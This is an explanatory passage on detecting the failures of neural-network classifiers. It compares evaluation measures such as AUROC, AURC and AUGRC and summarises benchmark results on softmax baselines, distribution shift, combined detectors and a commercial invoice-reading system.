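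Drag is the sum of forces over the whole surface, so its uncertainty depends on whether errors at different points cancel. Suppose 100 points each contribute an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 10, but if they all rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 100. NVIDIA warns that treating the points as independent gives a lower bound on the uncertainty, because a network's errors at neighbouring points tend to be related. With an ensemble or dropout sampling, engineers can avoid assuming independence by computing drag from each predicted surface and measuring how much the results vary.

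## How should detectors be compared, and which hold up?

Tangsali and colleagues' network predicted the drag of saloon cars well, although it had been trained only on cars with sloping backs. A test that counts every unfamiliar input as a failure would reward a detector for rejecting those good predictions. The kinds of input a test includes and how it averages over thresholds can also change which detector scores best.

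### What the test counts as a failure

Suppose a network correctly labels 90 of 100 sharp photographs and 80 of 100 slightly blurred ones. A perfect failure detector gives a high score to the 170 correct predictions and a low score to the 30 wrong ones. If researchers instead measure how well its scores separate sharp photographs from blurred ones, its AUROC is only 0.55, because 80 of the blurred photographs also get high scores. A detector that rejects only the blurred photographs gets an AUROC of 1, although it discards 80 correct predictions and accepts 10 wrong ones.

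According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, most research on out-of-distribution detection that involves a classifier grades scores by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images, although the stated aim of this research is to catch the classifier's mistakes. Even when all the unfamiliar images show new classes, such a test rewards a detector for accepting familiar images that the network got wrong.

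### What each measure rewards

The ten predictions from the start, with errors in seventh and tenth place, had an AURC of 0.058. The best possible order would give 0.031, so the excess AURC is 0.027. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed another measure, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It replaces selective risk with the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. After six acceptances that share is 0, after seven, eight or nine it is 1 in 10, and after ten it is 2 in 10:

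$$\text{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{10}(0+0+0+0+0+0+0.1+0.1+0.1+0.2) = 0.05$$

| Measure | These ten predictions | Best order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.2 |
| Excess AURC | 0.027 | 0 | 0.169 |
| AUGRC | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

For large tests, Traub and colleagues derive the AUGRC from the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

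The first term falls as the ranking improves, and the whole expression falls as accuracy improves. (For the ten predictions it gives 0.04 instead of 0.05, because it treats coverage as continuous. With thousands of predictions the difference disappears.)

The AURC doesn't always improve when the network and the ranking do. Compare three systems that each make ten predictions:

| System | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
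|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| B | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

System C makes more errors than A and ranks them worse, yet its AURC is lower. This is because A's top-ranked prediction is wrong, so A's selective risk is 100% when it accepts one prediction and 50% when it accepts two. Moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to the AURC, while moving one from seventh to sixth adds about 0.017. Either move adds 0.01 to the AUGRC.

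Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. A network trained with DeepGamblers, a method that adds an output for abstaining, was more accurate and ranked its errors better than one scored by entropy under dropout sampling. The dropout score still had the better AURC, because the DeepGamblers network was very confident in a few of its 446 errors. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the network may have been right about some of them.

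Switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. The AURC is still useful to an operator who plans to release only the most confident tenth of predictions, because confident errors matter a great deal there. But it gives 1% coverage as much weight as 80%, and few operators would release so few predictions.

Subtracting the best possible AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either, although Shin and Kim use the excess to compare networks of differing accuracy. In a large test with error rate $e$, a random order has an average AURC of $e$, and the best order has $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. The excess for a useless detector is therefore

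$$-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

which is 0.179 at a 20% error rate and 0.049 at 5%. The detector on the more accurate network looks much better, though both are guessing. Cattelan and Silva's rescaled AURC sets a random order to 1 on every network and so avoids this problem, but it keeps the heavy penalty for confident errors.

If the operator has a target accuracy, the simplest measure is coverage, the share of inputs the system can answer while meeting that target. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC on ImageNet than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer. But EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while the transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below half.

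### The softmax baseline across many kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues (ICLR 2023) built a benchmark to test scores from separate research fields on the same failures. They used six image datasets: wild animals photographed by automatic cameras, ImageNet objects grouped into broad classes (BREEDS), tissue samples that may contain tumours (CAMELYON), house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The shifts included new subclasses of familiar classes, new hospitals, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and entirely new classes.

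They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, usually five times each, and compared about a dozen scores. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for some of these scores on the convolutional networks. "Dropout average" is the MSP computed from probabilities averaged over 50 dropout runs.

| Test images | MSP | Dropout average | ConfidNet | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
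| Wild animals | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 90.2 |
| Wild animals, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 87.8 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 175 | 173 | 176 | 188 |
| Tissue samples | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 10.1 |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 143 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 | 312 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 285 | 270 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures, although the baselines did not lead on every dataset. ConfidNet did best of these four on tissue samples, from both familiar and new hospitals, but its AURC on wild animals was more than twice the MSP's. The best softmax score was often the dropout average, which takes fifty runs of the network instead of one.

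Scores designed for unfamiliar inputs did well only on new classes. For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance had a lower (better) AURC than the MSP on new classes from TinyImageNet (222 against 255). Its AURC was higher than the MSP's on corrupted images (83.4 against 69.0) and much higher on new subclasses (158 against 70.0). A comparison using only new classes would therefore have favored the Mahalanobis distance.

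The Mahalanobis distance doesn't always perform best, even in the new-class tests. With new kinds of wild animal, its AURC was 360, worse than the MSP's 267. These tests also leave out familiar images that the network misclassified, which isolates the detection of new classes but makes the task easier than in real use.

The AURC in such a test depends heavily on the mix of images, so it can be used to compare detectors within one test but not across different tests. The MSP scored 533 when the new classes were house numbers and 321 when they came from TinyImageNet, but this difference doesn't show that house numbers are much harder to detect. The standard test set of house numbers has about 26,000 images, against about 7,300 CIFAR-100 images that the network labelled correctly, and with that mix even a perfect detector would have an AURC of about 447.

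Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is. In the standard 32-bit format, a probability very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With two classes, logits of (18, 0) and (30, 0) both give an MSP of 1, so the score can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, the MSP was rounded to 1 for 82% of a vision transformer's predictions. The MSP's AUROC was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit. An experiment that computes the MSP in 32-bit arithmetic could therefore make a new score look much better than the MSP even if it has no better information about failures.

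Later studies also found the MSP hard to beat on familiar data. Kalita and Singh found that it outperformed perturbation scores on clean images in every model family they tested. Shin and Kim's CANARY improved on it under shift, but only by combining it with another score, and the gain was small where the MSP already performed well.

### New hospitals

A detector chosen for its performance on familiar images can do worse than the alternatives when the images come from a new source. For the vision transformers that classified tissue samples, the dropout average had an AURC (again multiplied by 1,000) of 0.05 at familiar hospitals, slightly better than the MSP's 0.09. At a new hospital, the dropout average's AURC was 304 and the MSP's was 62.5. Dropout changes the predictions as well as the scores, so extra errors may account for part of that difference, but a hospital relying on the system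 would be affected either way.

Other medical evidence suggests that no single detector is best. Kalita and Singh cite a benchmark of confidence scores for medical images under shift in which no score dominated. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that chest X-ray datasets can differ through dataset-specific biases and through concept shift, which no score computed from the image can reveal.

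A new score also has to add information to the scores a hospital already has. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests this by fitting two combinations of scores and comparing their AUROC and AURC. The first combines the margin with the disagreement between predictions on altered copies of an X-ray. The second adds a score from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the label. A saliency score that predicts errors on its own would add nothing in this test if it only repeated what the margin shows.

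### What 523 classifiers have in common

Comparing scores on a single network can hide how much the network matters. Galil and colleagues instead compared 523 trained ImageNet classifiers, mainly using the MSP. A large vision transformer had the highest AUROC, 0.885. One vision transformer could answer on 47% of the images at 99% accuracy, while no other design exceeded 30% coverage at that accuracy.

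The vision transformers that did well came from a few training procedures, and Galil and colleagues couldn't identify what those procedures had in common. The amount of training data didn't explain their performance, since some of them had no pretraining.

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in whether training used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the output of a "teacher". Distillation almost always improved the AUROC, and it helped more consistently than the other training methods they examined. Students often ranked their errors better than their own teachers did, and nobody has explained why.

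Better calibration went with better ranking in some network designs and worse ranking in others. Among 33 ResNets, the correlation between AUROC and calibration error was −0.74, so networks that ranked errors well also tended to be well calibrated. Among 28 XCiT transformers, the correlation was +0.76, meaning that those that ranked errors well tended to be poorly calibrated. A study of only one design could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the design it used.

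Dropout sampling lowered the AUROC in these tests. In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, it mostly helped on familiar images. The dropout average had a lower (better) AURC than the MSP on all six collections with convolutional networks, and on all but the wild animals with vision transformers. The studies used different networks, and Galil and colleagues scored the averaged probabilities by entropy. The choice of measure also matters, because dropout averaging can improve accuracy, which counts toward the AURC but not the AUROC. ConfidNet fares better on the AUROC because it improves the ranking without correcting any predictions. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was 72.7, against 67.0 for the dropout average.

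### The gap to an ideal detector

A score can fall short of perfection for reasons that no detector can fix. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define the gap at coverage $c$ as

$$\Delta(c) = \text{best possible accuracy at } c - \text{actual accuracy at } c$$

where the best possible accuracy comes from accepting every right prediction before any wrong one. For the ten predictions, the gap at 80% coverage is $100\% - 87.5\% = 12.5$ points. At 90% it is zero, because any selection of nine must include at least one error. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

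They list five causes of the gap:

- Noise makes some labels impossible to predict from the input.
- The network may be too simple to learn the best rule.
- The score may put inputs in the wrong order.
- A small test set makes the measurements vary by chance.
- Training may stop short of the best weights, or the data may shift.

Noise alone can produce a large excess AURC. If every prediction has the same 80% chance of being right, no detector can rank them by risk. The excess AURC would still average about 0.18, because the ideal order is based on which predictions turned out to be right.

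Rabanser and Papernot also give a formula that limits the gap to the sum of these parts. The formula as written can fail, so the parts are better treated as a checklist. For example, suppose a task has labels 0 and 1, every input has a 30% chance of being a 1, and a classifier always answers 1. The formula adds nothing for this bad rule and limits the gap to 0.3, but the actual gap at 30% coverage is 0.7.

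The experiments support the checklist even without the formula. On CIFAR-100, the gap to the ideal was smaller for larger networks than for a small one. On CIFAR-10 images, the gap was larger where human annotators disagreed more about the labels. It also grew as corruptions became stronger, and when a network that detects cancer in tissue received samples from a new hospital. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap more than any other method tested, which agrees with Postels and colleagues' results.

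Temperature scaling improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but left the gap almost unchanged. Galil and colleagues, however, found that it usually improved the ranking on ImageNet. In their data, the ranking tended to improve for classifiers whose best temperature was below 1 and worsen for those whose best temperature was above 1, which may explain why the results differ. The method therefore seems most useful for underconfident networks, as Cattelan and Silva also found.

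Two inputs that swap order at one temperature can stay swapped at all higher temperatures. In the earlier example with three classes, two inputs swapped at about 1.44 and were still swapped at 2. So the fact that inputs swap only at isolated temperatures does not show that reordering must be rare, as Rabanser and Papernot argue it does. How often reordering happens has to be measured, and it differs between networks.

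They also describe a test for whether a better ranking is possible. An engineer can train a second model to predict the network's mistakes and compare its predictions with the network's own confidence score. If the second model does better, the confidence score is missing some available information. If it doesn't, the remaining gap may come from noise, though a stronger second model might still do better.

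### Testing misclassified and unfamiliar inputs together

Real inputs include both familiar images that the network gets wrong and images of new classes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, test the two together. Their system answers only if two scores each pass their own threshold. One score indicates whether the input is familiar, and the other, the MSP, indicates whether the label is likely to be right.

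Their measure, DS-AURC (for "double scoring"), counts an accepted image as a failure if its predicted label is wrong or it belongs to a new class. Coverage is the share of familiar images accepted. When many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk. The table gives ordinary AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs of scores, both multiplied by 1,000.

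| Scores | CIFAR-100, similar new classes | CIFAR-100, distinct new classes | ImageNet, similar new classes | ImageNet, distinct new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| MSP and nearest neighbours | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |

On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the MSP lowered the AURC by 21% for distinct new classes and by 6% for similar ones. Li and colleagues conclude that detectors of unfamiliar inputs help mostly when the unfamiliar images look very different from familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues' results suggest the same, as does the overlap between cats and dogs in a network's features.

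Some of the improvement is automatic. A second score can't raise DS-AURC above the AURC of the MSP, because the calculation can always choose a second threshold that accepts everything. On a finite test set, even random numbers might appear slightly helpful as a second score. The calculation also picks the best thresholds using the test labels, which an operator doesn't have.

A separate experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with new classes from CIFAR-10, then tested them on CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits. They used the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The second score in this experiment was ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing a score.

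| Thresholds | MSP | ReAct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on the validation images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Chosen on the test images | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still gave the best result, but by only 1.1 points. Choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered the result by 5.9 points, so predicting which kind will appear in use mattered more than adding a second score.

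### SURE+

Li and colleagues also propose a training recipe, SURE+, which blends pairs of training images, heavily alters the pixels of others, seeks a flat minimum of the loss and averages the weights during training. The last two steps resemble the method Zhu and colleagues found to improve failure detection.

With the MSP as the only score, SURE+ lowered the DS-AURC on CIFAR-100 from 202 to 173 for similar new classes and from 368 to 314 for distinct ones. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the gain came from making fewer errors. Without the heavy pixel alterations, the recipe scored 368 on distinct classes, the same as ordinary training.

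SURE+ had a less consistent advantage on ImageNet, where they adapted a large pretrained transformer. With the MSP, SURE+ lowered the DS-AURC from 168 to 156 for similar new classes and from 48 to 38 for distinct ones. With the Mahalanobis distance as the second score, SURE+ made no difference for similar classes (154.6 with or without it), while PixMix, an older method of altering images, reached 139.8. The best training method therefore depended on the detector used with it.

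A recipe can also help with one shift and hurt with another. On CIFAR-100, RegMixup, the image-blending part of SURE+, improved the result for similar new classes when used alone (184 against 202) but worsened it for distinct ones (399 against 368). None of these tests included altered images of familiar classes. A model can still classify such images correctly, so counting every accepted image as a failure would penalise right answers.

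### Invoices at Basware

Benchmarks use public images, but companies have their own data and an existing baseline. Basware, a Finnish software company, reads invoices automatically and sends doubtful ones to people, which costs money. *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) presents a new failure detector for this system that leaves the models that read the invoices unchanged.

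Six models each produce a heatmap showing where on the page they locate a field, such as the total or the invoice number. The detector combines the heatmaps in three stages:

1. For each of five important fields, a small network compares the six heatmaps and learns whether the system read that field correctly.
2. A set of decision trees takes 24 features from each of these networks, along with statistics about the heatmaps and the models' agreement. It predicts whether all five fields are right.
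3. A calibration step turns the result into a probability for the whole invoice.

On about 24,000 invoices held out of training, the AUROC rose from 0.795 for the old confidence score to 0.911. At the precision Basware required, coverage rose from 65.6% to 73.2%, or about 1,800 more invoices handled without a person, with no increase in the error rate. Scoring an invoice takes about 0.1 seconds.

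ConfidNet, which also learns from a network's mistakes, improved on the MSP's AUROC by no more than 0.006. Basware's detector had more room to improve on the old score, which was weak. It also had about 240,000 invoices and could use the disagreement among six models, which a single deterministic network doesn't provide.

The 73.2% is an estimate, based on stored invoices, of what the detector would achieve in use. Kivimäki and colleagues compared the detector with a score based on heatmap statistics, but the working system relied mainly on counting how many models agreed, so the gain over actual practice could differ. They also used only single-page invoices whose layout the system had already recognised, so an operator would need to measure the error rate on unfamiliar layouts before using the same threshold.
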